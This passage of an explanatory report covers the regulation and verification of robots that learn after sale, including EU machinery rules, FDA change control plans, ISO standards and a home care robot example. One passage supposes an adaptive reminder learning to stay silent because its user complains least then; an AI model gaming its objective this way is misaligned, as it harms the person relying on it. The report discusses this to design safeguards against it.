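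By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate through trials alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one arm. Assessors therefore rely mainly on analysis of how often components fail, whether a second channel takes over and whether the system detects its own faults. They can do this for a sensor and a speed limiter, but nobody has an equivalent method for a model with billions of parameters. The certificate also doesn't fix the arm's task, so a customer could change it every day without affecting the certified functions, provided that the new task did not add a hazard such as a blade in the gripper.

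### A standard for robots that can fall

A fixed arm can make itself safe by stopping, but a humanoid on two legs may fall over if it loses power. An emergency-stop button that cuts the power could therefore injure someone nearby. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kg), and Michele Silva of Reynolds & Moore, a safety engineering firm, told Mint that one "can fall over and crush you". A robot 1.7 metres tall that toppled stiffly could hit anything within about 1.7 metres, an area of about 9 square metres.

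The International Organization for Standardization is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots of this kind. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports a talk about it by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade body A3. The experts drafting the standard found it hard to agree on what counts as a humanoid, since designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels, so they chose to cover "dynamically stable" robots, which have to keep balancing and can fall if the power fails. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and some that balance on wheels. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they aim to publish the standard in about May 2028.

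Franklin calls this schedule fast for a standard, but the first large deployments will probably come before the standard does. The standard covers only industrial robots, so it would not directly apply to a humanoid in Ruth's kitchen. Although standards are not laws, Franklin expects customers and regulators to demand certification.

In the meantime, makers have their own ways of dealing with falls. David Reger, the founder of the German company Neura Robotics, says that its 80 kg humanoid will try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, will collapse onto itself like a demolished building. An independent test would need to show that this also works when the robot is leaning forward with a load. Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases that hold the battery and electronics, and its co-founder says they will not fall. This removes most of the problem, but the robots can't climb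 stairs.

Other makers think the danger is exaggerated or outweighed. Brad Porter of Cobot says his company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't need a crushing grip. Wei Ding of Noble Machines argues that sending a robot to work beside toxic chemicals or heavy machinery protects the person who would otherwise be there. Ding's argument is strong for a mine or a construction site, but it doesn't apply to a home, where the robot would introduce a hazard that Ruth doesn't face now.

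## What European machinery law and American medical-device rules allow a machine to change

Lawmakers have already decided some of what a machine may change after sale, although ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that can fall, will not be ready before 2028. From 20 January 2027, anyone selling machines in Europe will have to follow the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates robots that treat or assist patients and can approve a plan for future changes when it approves the device. Under both sets of rules, a machine may change without a new assessment if its maker defined the limits of those changes beforehand.

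The Machinery Regulation does not cover every robot. It excludes aircraft, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances that come under EU laws on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner with Wi-Fi is probably excluded as a household appliance. Ruth's robot, which has an arm and a tray, might also be excluded if a court accepted that it is a household appliance.

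### What counts as self-evolving behaviour

The strictest assessment rules apply to safety components that use machine learning, have at least partly "self-evolving" behaviour, and perform a safety function, such as stopping the robot when somebody comes too close. The same rules apply to systems of this kind that a maker builds into a machine.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or also networks trained in the factory and then frozen. Intertek (2025), a company that tests and certifies products, favours the wider meaning. It argues that a trained network is unpredictable because of how it learned, whether or not it is still learning. On this reading, the frozen switch that controlled when the four-legged robot braked would count as self-evolving.

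"Evolving" describes change, while Intertek's argument, though reasonable about risk, concerns complexity. If every trained network evolved by itself, the phrase would add nothing to "using machine learning". Other parts of the regulation also fit the narrower meaning better. For example, makers have to consider hazards that could arise from a machine's "intended evolution" during its life and control changes during its "learning phase". Intertek would also gain business from the wider meaning.

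The European Commission is preparing a guide that may help. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released four provisional chapters by early November 2026, but the drafting group had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions. The guide won't be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A cautious maker would plan for the wider meaning in the meantime.

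### When an outside body has to assess the machine

In the European Union, makers can assess most machines themselves, but for a self-evolving safety system they have to use a notified body, an organisation officially designated to assess products. The notified body can examine a sample design and leave the maker to ensure that every unit matches it, approve the maker's whole quality system, or examine each unit.

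Examining a sample works less well for robots that learn at home, because 10,000 units that match on the day of sale may all differ a month later. The notified body can examine the starting network, the learning procedure and the limits on it, but not the networks the robots will eventually have.

| Part of the robot | Who can assess it |
|---|---|
| A large model that chooses and makes movements, with a separate system for safety | The maker |
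| A scanner that detects people, built to harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements | The maker |
| A frozen network that detects people, where no such standards exist | A notified body |
| A network that goes on learning how to detect people | A notified body |

(A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A maker who follows it gets a legal presumption of meeting the requirements it covers.)

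The frozen network needs assessment by a notified body even if "self-evolving" is read narrowly. Devices that detect people are on a separate list, and makers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a representative of the standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. The Commission said makers could not avoid outside assessment because standards were late. For networks that detect people, the meaning of "self-evolving" may therefore make little practical difference until suitable standards exist.

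The large model in the table's first row is much harder to verify than a scanner, yet its maker doesn't need an outside assessor to check it. This makes sense if the separate safety system covers every serious hazard, but a scanner that stops the robot near people would not prevent the robot from leaving a pan on a lit stove.

### Limits, records and correction

The Machinery Regulation lets a machine change its own settings or rules unless the change could lead to a hazardous situation. The same restriction applies to changes that operators make and to changes during learning. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and a self-evolving machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space".

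In effect, the maker has to show that

for every setting θ in the permitted set Θ, the machine remains safe

and not only that the machine is safe with the settings it had when it left the factory. The proof about the corridor network, which held for any weights between 0 and 1.1, had this form. If a robot may learn to travel at any speed up to 0.8 m/s, its stopping distance has to be adequate at 0.8 m/s, even if it leaves the factory set to 0.3.

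A defined task is a useful limit for a robot that only mows lawns. It restricts a general-purpose robot much less, since a task defined as "household chores" includes carrying boiling water and knives. The maker of a general-purpose robot would have to write narrower limits, such as a maximum gripping force or a list of objects it must not lift.

The European Union also requires makers to provide for the following:

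- a log of interventions and of each version of the safety software, for five years after each upload
- data on the decisions of software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines, for one year after collection
- a way to identify the installed software and to detect changes to it
- a way to correct a self-evolving machine at any time to keep it safe.

Because the two retention periods differ, an authority that investigates an accident 18 months later can find out which software the robot was running, but the data on what that software decided may have been deleted. The regulation also reserves these records for showing authorities that the machine complies, so it gives Ruth no right to see them if the robot injures her.

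Anyone other than the maker who carries out a "substantial modification" of a machine takes on the maker's legal duties. Such a modification is a physical or digital change that the maker did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require certain further protection, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable. Tom would be exempt because he is a non-professional changing his own machine for his own use. Teaching the robot a rule through a program like TeachMe would probably not count as a substantial modification anyway, since the maker planned for people to add rules.

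### What the 2026 amendments changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to apply its requirements for high-risk systems directly to machinery from August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, instead moved machinery to a list of products that follow their own sector's rules. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's provisions on subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

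The Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour still start in January 2027. For up to 18 months after that, makers will have to keep the behaviour of learning machines within limits, but may not yet have to meet the extra requirements taken from the AI Act.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that machine makers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that deals with workplace safety standards, notes that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. The digital rights network EDRi had urged lawmakers to reject the wider deal as a rollback of safeguards, and its *AI Omnibus deal* lists the treatment of machinery as a concern. EU lawmakers answer that the new requirements must give protection consistent with the AI Act's. Whether they do will depend on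 the text the Commission writes.

The amendments also clarify when AI performs a safety function under the AI Act. It does so if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if the provider intends it only for convenience, efficiency or automation. The European Union's definition of a safety component also includes anything whose failure endangers health and safety, so a maker could not avoid the rules just by describing a feature that steadies the user as a comfort feature.

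### How the FDA moved from locked algorithms to approved plans

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA distinguished between locked and adaptive algorithms in medical software. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. Until then, the FDA had mostly authorised locked algorithms, and a maker who wanted to improve one significantly might have to submit it for review again.

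The paper proposed that makers could submit two things in advance: a description of the changes they expected to make and a protocol for making them safely. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, calls the result a predetermined change control plan. The plan has three parts:

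1. The description of modifications states what the maker intends to change, such as a network's accuracy or the sensors from which it accepts data.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it, including the scores it must reach.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes might affect one another.

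The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release any change that follows the plan and passes the plan's tests without asking the FDA again. A change outside the plan may need a new submission.

The changes in a plan must be specific enough to test, and the device must keep the same intended use. Makers must also state whether each change will be automatic or manual, and whether every device will receive it or some will have their own version for a particular clinic or patient. A plan can therefore cover a frozen network that the maker replaces twice a year, or a robot that adjusts itself to its user, though the robot would need much more evidence.

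Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. It helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart. A neural network assesses the image and generates instructions for moving the probe, which the user follows rather like a robot arm following its controller. The authorisation shows that the maker could describe its future changes well enough to satisfy the FDA. Finding out whether later updates helped patients would require comparing images or diagnoses from before and after each update.

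The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The 2026 amendments do not list this rule among those that the Commission must carry over to machinery. The omission may not matter much, because the Machinery Regulation's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the maker foresaw or planned.

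### A walking-assistance robot under both regimes

Suppose a company makes a powered brace that pushes the wearer's thighs forward at each step. After every walk, the brace adjusts the strength and timing of the push to suit the wearer. The company's risk assessment sets three limits: a push of up to 12 newton-metres at each hip, timing up to 5% of a stride early or late, and walking speeds up to 1.2 m/s.

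In the United States, the company sells the brace on prescription to patients with weak legs, so the brace is a medical device. In Europe, the company sells it to healthy older people who want help on hills, so the Machinery Regulation applies. If the company sold the brace to European patients, the EU's medical-device law would take precedence wherever it covered the same risks. The AI Act's high-risk requirements could also apply directly, because the 2026 amendments moved only machinery to the list of products exempt from their direct application.

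| Change | Europe, for healthy users | United States, for patients |
|---|---|---|
| The brace adjusts its push within the limits | Free, if the risk assessment covers the whole range | Free, if the FDA reviewed the brace with this feature |
| The maker retrains the network that recognises stairs | The maker checks the new version, and a notified body may also have to if the network performs a safety function | Needs no new submission if it follows the approved plan |
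| Each brace retrains its own network overnight | Allowed within safe limits, with outside assessment beforehand if the network performs a safety function | A plan could cover this if it explains how each brace will test its update |
| The maker raises the limit to 20 newton-metres | Needs a new risk assessment, and further approval if a notified body approved the old limit | Probably needs a new submission, unless the plan included it |
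| The maker offers the brace to children | Needs a new risk assessment | Probably needs a new submission, because the group of patients has changed |

The maker has to test the range of settings before allowing the brace to adjust itself. Dividing strength, timing and speed into ten levels each gives 1,000 combinations. Testing each combination for twenty strides of 1.1 seconds would take about six hours on a test rig.

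But a push that is safe when the wearer expects it might cause a stumble if it arrives suddenly. There are 999,000 ways to switch from one combination to another, and testing each for 20 strides would take about 254 days. If the brace could change only one of the three quantities at a time, and only by one level, testing the remaining 5,400 switches would take 33 hours. Limiting how fast the brace may adapt can therefore save far more testing than limiting how far it may adapt.

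Even a complete set of rig tests wouldn't show how the brace performs when its wearer is tired or nervous, or how the wearer's walk may change as they come to rely on it. The maker would also need trials with people, and a way to notice if wearers started to fall more often.

### Aircraft, factories and personal care

Aviation regulators have been more cautious about systems that learn in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers networks that learn before approval and then stay fixed, but not networks that learn in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's AI plan from the same year separates "learned" systems from "learning" ones and begins with the learned ones. Networks like the ACAS Xu prototypes would fit this approach, because engineers could verify each retrained version as a new design before aircraft used it.

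This suits aircraft better than it would suit the brace, because every aircraft of one type needs much the same collision-avoidance advice and would gain little from learning its own. Aviation also keeps its own rules under the 2026 amendments, but the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tools, the workpiece and the people nearby. The standard requires makers to show that safety functions are reliable enough and to protect safety settings from unauthorised changes. As with the certified arm from Mantis Robotics, a factory can change the robot's task but has to reconsider the risks if the new task adds a hazard. Although the standard was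 not written around robots that learn, it already separates the task, which may change often, from the safety functions and settings, which should rarely change.

ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal-care robots, including wearable ones that help healthy people walk. It excludes medical devices, so it would be relevant to the European brace but not the American one. Under the standard, makers can reduce the risk from wrong decisions either by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong decision can do. Limiting the harm is usually easier for a network that nobody can fully verify. For example, a mechanical clutch could keep the brace from pushing too hard even if it misjudged the wearer's stride.

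In Europe, following an international standard brings a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission cites the European version in the EU's Official Journal. At the 2025 meeting, the standards bodies reported that copyright problems resulting from a court judgment were delaying the citation of standards shared with ISO, which include most of the general machinery standards.

### Objections to approved ranges

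A range the maker fixes in advance may exclude an adaptation that a patient needs. Suppose a patient with a stiff ankle walks best when the push comes 7% of a stride early. The brace must stop at 5%, even if its data clearly show that 7% would be better. The maker could ask the FDA to authorise a wider range. But the FDA aims to decide on this kind of submission within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers, and a patient on a six-week rehabilitation course would have finished by then.

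The FDA says it can approve a range only if it can review evidence for all of it. A maker can ask for a wider range from the start and do more testing. For the brace, doubling the timing range would increase the time needed to test gradual changes from 33 hours to about 67. That is practical on a rig, but testing the wider range in trials with patients could be much more expensive, and few patients may need it.

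Assessors may also lack methods. In April 2025, less than two years before the EU Machinery Regulation was due to apply, Ireland asked the European Commission whether machinery and AI would need two different notified bodies, and the Commission could not yet give a definitive answer. The standards bodies' representative also said that few machines appeared to use AI-based safety systems, so assessors have had little chance to learn from practice.

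Regulators and assessors have since made some progress. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) includes a sheet on the two categories of self-evolving safety system. IBF Solutions describes a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, as the first basis for developing and controlling safety functions that use AI. The 2026 amendments let makers rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. A large network is still hard to verify, but a notified body could ask the maker to add a runtime monitor.

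Small losses can also add up over successive updates. Suppose the brace detects 99% of stumbles, and the maker's plan allows each new version to be up to half a percentage point worse than the last in return for some other improvement. After ten updates, the brace could detect only 94% and miss six times as many stumbles as the original, even though every update had passed its test. If the plan compared each version with the original instead, every version that passed would detect at least 98.5%.

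American law applies this principle when a company seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with another company's device that has a plan. The company must use the version that the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed later under the plan. This prevents small losses from passing from one company's device to the next, but a plan still needs its own fixed baseline to prevent them within a single device. In Europe, the five-year log of software versions would let an authority trace how a safety function declined, but only after someone had requested the log.

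## How to decide which functions to fix and which to let learn

European and American law both let a machine change within limits its maker has defined, but the maker has to decide which functions should change. The systems described so far help with that decision because their makers made different choices and got different evidence.

| System | What may change after release | Who changes it | Evidence | What the evidence misses |
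|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robot with 31 default behaviours | Nothing, until somebody edits the database | Engineers | Exhaustive check of a model with 130,593 states | Blocked routes, stuck sensors, people who ignore the robot |
| The same robot with TeachMe | The list of rules | Users and carers | Comparison of each new rule with every existing one | Rules that only partly overlap, and harmful rules that conflict with nothing |
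| Puzzle tutor | The order of lessons | The robot, after assessing the learner | Controlled trial of how much people improved | Needs that the designers did not foresee |
| Prototype aircraft networks | Nothing, until retraining | Engineers | Proofs that cover every input in a range | Whether the aircraft avoid a collision |
| Running robot with a fallback | Nothing, until retraining | Engineers | Collision counts in simulation and on three real courses | Slippery floors and moving obstacles |
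| Household robot with a general-purpose model | Nothing, until retraining | The maker | Average progress in about 90 trials in three homes | Breakages, rare failures, most kinds of home |
| Walking brace (imaginary) | The strength and timing of its push, within limits | The brace, after each walk | Rig tests across the permitted range, trials with wearers | Rare stumbles, and wearers who come to rely on it |

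Four of the seven systems don't change in use, but the evidence about them ranges from a proof covering every input to an average over 90 trials. Freezing a system keeps the evidence about it valid but doesn't make weak evidence stronger. Some systems that do change are easier to check, such as the tutor, which has only 455 ways to share out division problems.

### Why the choice belongs to each function

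A maker can fix some of a robot's functions and let it learn others. Ruth's robot could brake the same way every time she steps in front of it and still learn which songs she likes. Mantis Robotics' certified industrial arm already separates its task from its safety functions in this way.

This works only if the changing functions can't disable the fixed ones. *Does A Loss Of Social Credibility Impact Robot Safety?*, by Menon and Holthaus, points out that a user might teach the Care-O-bot to stay in another room, where it couldn't perform any safety function that depends on observing the person. Tom's quiet hours affected the fridge alert in a similar way. So for each fixed function, the maker should list what it needs, such as a place in the house, battery power or the use of the speaker, and prevent other functions from taking these away.

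A fixed function is also easier to show to be reliable if engineers define it narrowly. IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, gives the example of a guard door that stops five motors when opened, although only two of them endanger a person at that door. If engineers define the safety function as stopping all five motors, they have to add together all five failure rates, and the total may be too high. If they define it as stopping the two dangerous motors, they can leave out the failure rates of the other three.

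### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, divide the control of an autonomous system into three layers:

- Reactions are fast responses to the surroundings, like those of an autopilot.
- Rules are explicit descriptions of required behaviour, like the rules of the air.
- Principles are general priorities for unexpected situations, including those in which the system may have to break a rule. Pilots call the equivalent skill airmanship.

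The robot in Ruth's house uses a reaction to brake and avoid her, and a rule to announce an open fridge. If she falls at ten in the morning, it needs a principle that lets it break Tom's quiet hours.

The layers help engineers choose a method of checking. Model checking suits rules well, as it did for the Care-O-bot. Engineers can also apply it to reactions, but they soon need either very coarse models or special techniques for continuous motion. Runtime monitoring works for both rules and reactions, but Fisher and colleagues consider it unsuitable where even one violation would be unacceptable, because it detects a violation only as it happens or afterwards. A monitor that blocks actions in advance avoids this objection if it predicts violations correctly. For principles, Fisher and colleagues knew of some work with formal methods but no proposals for testing.

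They also suggest a way to find unwritten requirements. If a person currently does the job, engineers can study what that person must prove to get a licence, then list what the examiners take for granted. For example, no rule tells pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off. A human carer who saw Ruth holding an empty tablet packet would hesitate before offering her another dose, but a robot would hesitate only if somebody had thought of that situation.

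A specification should state how much the system must do as well as what it must avoid. Fisher and colleagues observe that an air traffic control system could prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft. Similarly, a care robot could avoid every collision by never leaving its charger.

The framework doesn't show how much evidence is enough, and a function's layer is a poor guide to its danger. Steering a vacuum cleaner round a chair leg and holding Ruth up as she stands are both reactions, but a mistake in the second is more dangerous. If a robot keeps learning after release, Fisher and colleagues say that somebody or something should check each new behaviour against the regulations. This requires either taking the robot out of service for a while or using a method fast enough to check it while it runs. They treat the verification of systems that learn in use as an open research problem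 and suggest limiting what such systems can learn.

### The risk graph in ISO 13849

ISO 13849, the standard behind the Mantis certificate, includes a more direct way to judge danger. Its risk graph gives each safety function a required performance level from a to e, where e demands the greatest reliability. IFA explains the three judgements involved:

- Severity: would the injury be slight and normally reversible, or serious, meaning normally irreversible or fatal?
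- Exposure: are people in danger rarely and briefly, or often or for long periods? More than once every 15 minutes counts as often.
- Avoidance: could a person get out of the way under some conditions, or hardly ever?

| Injury | Exposure | Level if people can avoid harm | Level if they hardly ever can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare and brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Rare and brief | c | d |
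| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

Engineers make these judgements as though the safety function did not exist. Suppose Ruth's robot had no way of stopping for people. It could knock her over, and at eighty-three she might never fully recover, so the injury would count as serious. It passes her many times an hour, so exposure is frequent. The stopping function would need level d, like the Mantis arm, if she could step aside, and level e if she could not.

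The 2023 edition gives more help with that last judgement. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), harm counts as hardly avoidable if the danger arises too fast, there is too little space to escape, or people can't easily perceive the danger. Any one of these is enough, but unskilled users and complicated operation count only in combination with other unfavourable factors. The same robot may therefore need level e in Ruth's narrow hall but only level d in a large, open room.

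The graph determines how reliable a safety function must be, but not whether it may learn. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition sets no specific requirements for software that uses AI. The edition's rules on adjusting safety settings cover manual changes by authorised people and exclude automatic ones. If a robot tuned its own stopping distance, its maker could use the graph to find the required level of reliability, but would need another source to learn how to show that the robot met it.

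The graph also fits some functions of a care robot poorly. Menon and Holthaus distinguish physical hazards, such as the robot's weight, from functional hazards, such as a missed medicine reminder. Ruth risks illness from a missed dose with or without a robot, and the reminder reduces that risk only if she takes her tablets, so the judgements the graph requires about exposure and avoidance are hard to make.

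### York's methods for assuring machine learning

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, developed at the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), explains how to build a safety case for components that learn. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The process has six stages: defining the component's role in safety, writing its requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. If verification reveals a fault, the team returns to an earlier stage.

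Much of the value comes from making vague requirements precise. In one example, a car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing and locate them correctly. For the network, this becomes a requirement that an engineer can measure. Each rectangle the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest rectangle that contains the whole pedestrian.

Hawkins and colleagues also say that a learned component may need less assurance if a conventional component backs it up or a person supervises it. But they warn makers to consider automation bias, the tendency of people to trust an automated system too readily. If Tom is meant to catch the robot's mistakes, its maker should find out whether he would still be watching for them after six months without a mistake.

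The method takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a component for emergency braking when a pedestrian is ahead, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. That much work is reasonable for one network that every robot shares, but impractical if each robot's network is different.

AMLAS was written mainly for networks that learn from a set of examples before release. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Because there is no fixed set of examples to inspect, developers write a training plan and a test plan, and an independent team writes a verification plan. Requirements usually have to cover whole sequences of actions, since one turn of a wheel is seldom safe or unsafe in itself.

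The example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It must also limit collisions, but the wording of that requirement is unclear. Read literally, it requires the vehicle to avoid the obstacle with a probability of 0.1, but the intended limit was presumably a 10% chance of hitting it.

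Before using these methods, makers have to decide whether to use learning and how much risk to accept. Hawkins and colleagues say that makers can base the acceptable risk on comparison with an existing system, on standards, or on the views of experts and users.

### Five questions about each function

A maker could follow all of this guidance and still not know whether a particular function should learn. The five questions below combine the guidance with what happened in the earlier cases. They are not a published method, and nobody has tested whether using them leads to better robots.

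1. How bad is the worst error, and can anyone undo it? This extends the severity judgement in the risk graph. A dull joke does no lasting harm, but a double dose of medicine might.
2. Can somebody write down what the function must do and must never do? Without a written requirement, engineers have nothing to verify.
3. How much do users differ, and how much do their needs change? The tutoring experiments showed the value of adapting to differences, while most people want much the same thing from a vacuum cleaner.
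4. Can a monitor or a person step in before the harm occurs? A carer may have hours to correct a missed dose but no time to prevent a collision.
5. Can somebody check a change before the robot uses it? TeachMe's comparison of rules takes less than a second, whereas a newly trained household model may need thousands of trials.

If users barely differ, adapting to them brings little benefit, and the maker should fix the function. If users differ and the worst error is minor and reversible, the robot can learn freely. If an error could be serious but a monitor can reliably prevent it, the robot can learn within the limits the monitor enforces.

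If an error could be serious and nothing could prevent it in time, somebody has to check every change before the robot uses it. In practice, this limits what the robot can learn to a range of settings or a kind of rule that the maker knows how to check. If the changes can't be checked, the function should not learn in use. If the maker can't show that even a fixed version is safe enough, the robot should not perform the function at all.

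### A home care robot

The table applies these questions to five functions that Ruth's robot might have.

| Function | What to fix | What may change | How to check a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping near people | Top speed, braking and the minimum gap | Any extra distance a person prefers | No new check needed above the minimum |
| Medicine reminders | The medicine, the dose, the deadline and the alert to a carer | Voice, wording, place and exact moment | Check every permitted version before release |
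| Conversation | What the robot may say about medicine, and which functions conversation may control | Topics, jokes and style | Users can correct it afterwards |
| Learned routes | Forbidden areas, speed and stopping | The path and the time of each trip | Try the new route in simulation first |
| Physical support | Limits on force, and a safe way to lower the person | The amount of help, in small steps | A therapist approves each wider range |

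Stopping near people has to be fixed because an error could cause serious injury within a fraction of a second. The requirement is easy to write. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s, with the same reaction time, braking and rate of checking as the faster robot in the earlier stopping calculation, must start to stop when a person walking towards it is about 0.56 m away. Ruth may prefer it to stay 1.5 m away, and the robot can safely learn that preference. Menon and Holthaus cite research in which people wanted less personal space around robots they liked, so the learned distance might shrink as Ruth grew fond of the robot. The fixed minimum would keep it from shrinking too far.

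Conversation is at the other extreme and suits learning, because people differ greatly in what they enjoy talking about, nobody can write a complete specification of good company, and most mistakes are harmless. But if Ruth asks whether she has taken her tablets, the robot should answer from the tablet dispenser's record or admit that it doesn't know, and should never let a language model guess. The conversation function should also be unable to cancel safety functions, so that an irritable "stop nagging me" doesn't end her reminders.

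A badly chosen route usually causes only delay, because the separate stopping function halts the robot when someone is in the way. The maker can write requirements like those for the simulated delivery vehicle: reach the room in time, don't wait in doorways, and touch nobody. Another computer could test a proposed route overnight, leaving the robot available to Ruth, and keep the old route if the new one failed. The test should also check that the robot can still carry out its other duties, because a quiet route may be a bad one if it leaves the robot parked two rooms away from her.

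Physical support is the hardest of the five. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe rehabilitation robots that must keep a person upright while helping as little as possible, because too much help reduces the benefit of the exercise. They ask how to specify safety without over-assistance, and how to prove that a controller achieves it. The right amount of help also changes as the person tires. If the robot stops and lets go while holding half of Ruth's weight, it will drop her.

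The maker of the current Care-O-bot should leave out physical support. Menon and Holthaus report that laser scanners around the robot's base detect obstacles at ankle height and can trigger an emergency stop. But the arm joints have no sensors, so nothing protects a person from being crushed there, and somebody has to watch the robot constantly when it uses its arms near people. A device built for physical support could adapt within force limits its maker had tested.

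### When a fixed reminder is unsafe

Medicine reminders seem well suited to fixed behaviour. If a robot is programmed to say "Please take your tablets" in the same voice at five o'clock every day, a model checker could prove that it always will, and the proof would remain valid for years.

But Ruth may come to ignore the reminder, as she might the fridge alert. Menon and Holthaus cite interviews in which people found a robot's reminders irritating if they came too often, in a mechanical voice or at a bad moment. An irritated user may even switch the robot off, and Ruth would then also lose the fridge alert and any warning that the oven is on. That would make the reminder unsafe for her, even though it had never malfunctioned.

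Factories have a similar problem with workers who bypass guards that slow them down. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849 requires designers to give people as little reason as possible to defeat a safety function, and to consider, when they first define the function, whether it is practical.

Menon and Holthaus propose that a robot should estimate its "social credibility", a measure of how well it follows the social norms of the home. If this falls close to the level at which the person would stop engaging, the robot should interrupt less. It could approach more slowly, lower its voice, show a message on its screen or postpone routine offers of a drink, but urgent warnings would stay urgent. This is plausible, but theirs is a position paper with no user study, and they don't explain how a robot could measure the threshold. Some of their evidence comes from other fields, such as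 a study in which drivers wanted to be able to switch off an irritating speed warning even though they considered it helpful.

An adaptive reminder can fail too, if the robot learns that Ruth complains least when it says nothing. A half-hour deadline for speaking, like the one suggested earlier for Paro, would prevent the silence but not a missed dose. The maker can instead set the deadline for the result:

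□ ( due ⇒ ◇[0,30] ( taken ∨ carer told ) )

Here ∨ means "or" and the numbers are minutes. Whenever a dose is due, either the dispenser must record within half an hour that Ruth has taken it, or the robot must alert a carer. A separate rule would limit the number of doses. The robot can adapt its reminders within the half hour, but it should learn from whether she takes the tablets. If the timer and the alert are separate from the learning software, a proof about them will hold whatever the robot learns.

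The dispenser can record that it released the tablets, but still not that Ruth swallowed them. She may also have decided not to take them, in which case alerting Tom overrides her privacy. The maker should settle with her beforehand whether Tom should be alerted in that case, because this question can't be resolved by proof.

### How many trials an improvement is worth

A simple calculation can show how much testing an adaptive function needs before its benefits outweigh its risks. Let g be the average gain from adaptation each time the robot uses the function. Let h be the harm from one new fault, and p the probability of that fault on each use. Adaptation is worthwhile on average if

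p × h < g

After n trials without a fault, p could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, by the rule used earlier for household robots. Putting this pessimistic value into the inequality gives

3h/n < g, so n > 3h/g

For the tablets, gain and harm can both be measured in missed doses. If Ruth ignores the fixed reminder one day in ten, and an adaptive reminder would always work apart from any new fault, then g is 0.1. The number of trials needed depends heavily on how much harm a new fault could cause.

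| Worst new fault | h | h ÷ g | Clean trials needed | Time for one robot at one dose a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth misses a dose | 1 | 10 | More than 30 | About a month |
| Ruth takes a double dose, which is 10,000 times as bad | 10,000 | 100,000 | More than 300,000 | More than 800 years |

Ten thousand robots could complete 300,000 trials in a month, but their owners would bear the risk. A better solution is a lock on the dispenser that releases only one dose a day. If the lock reliably prevents double doses whatever the reminder learns, the worst remaining fault is a missed dose, and about 30 trials without a fault are enough again. The lock also needs evidence that it works, but it is simple and does not have to change.

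The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The conditions for the 3/n rule hold: the trials are independent and realistic, and somebody notices every fault.
- The robot stays the same during and after the trials, or its maker can show that the evidence covers every version.
- The maker knows the gain. If adaptation prevented only one missed dose in 50 days instead of one in ten, the requirement would rise from 30 trials to 150.
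- Gain and harm fit on one scale. Somebody has to decide that a double dose is 10,000 times as bad as a missed one, and a doctor might give a very different figure for a different medicine.
- 95% confidence is enough. At 99%, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so the examples need 46 and 460,000 trials.

### Who bears the risk

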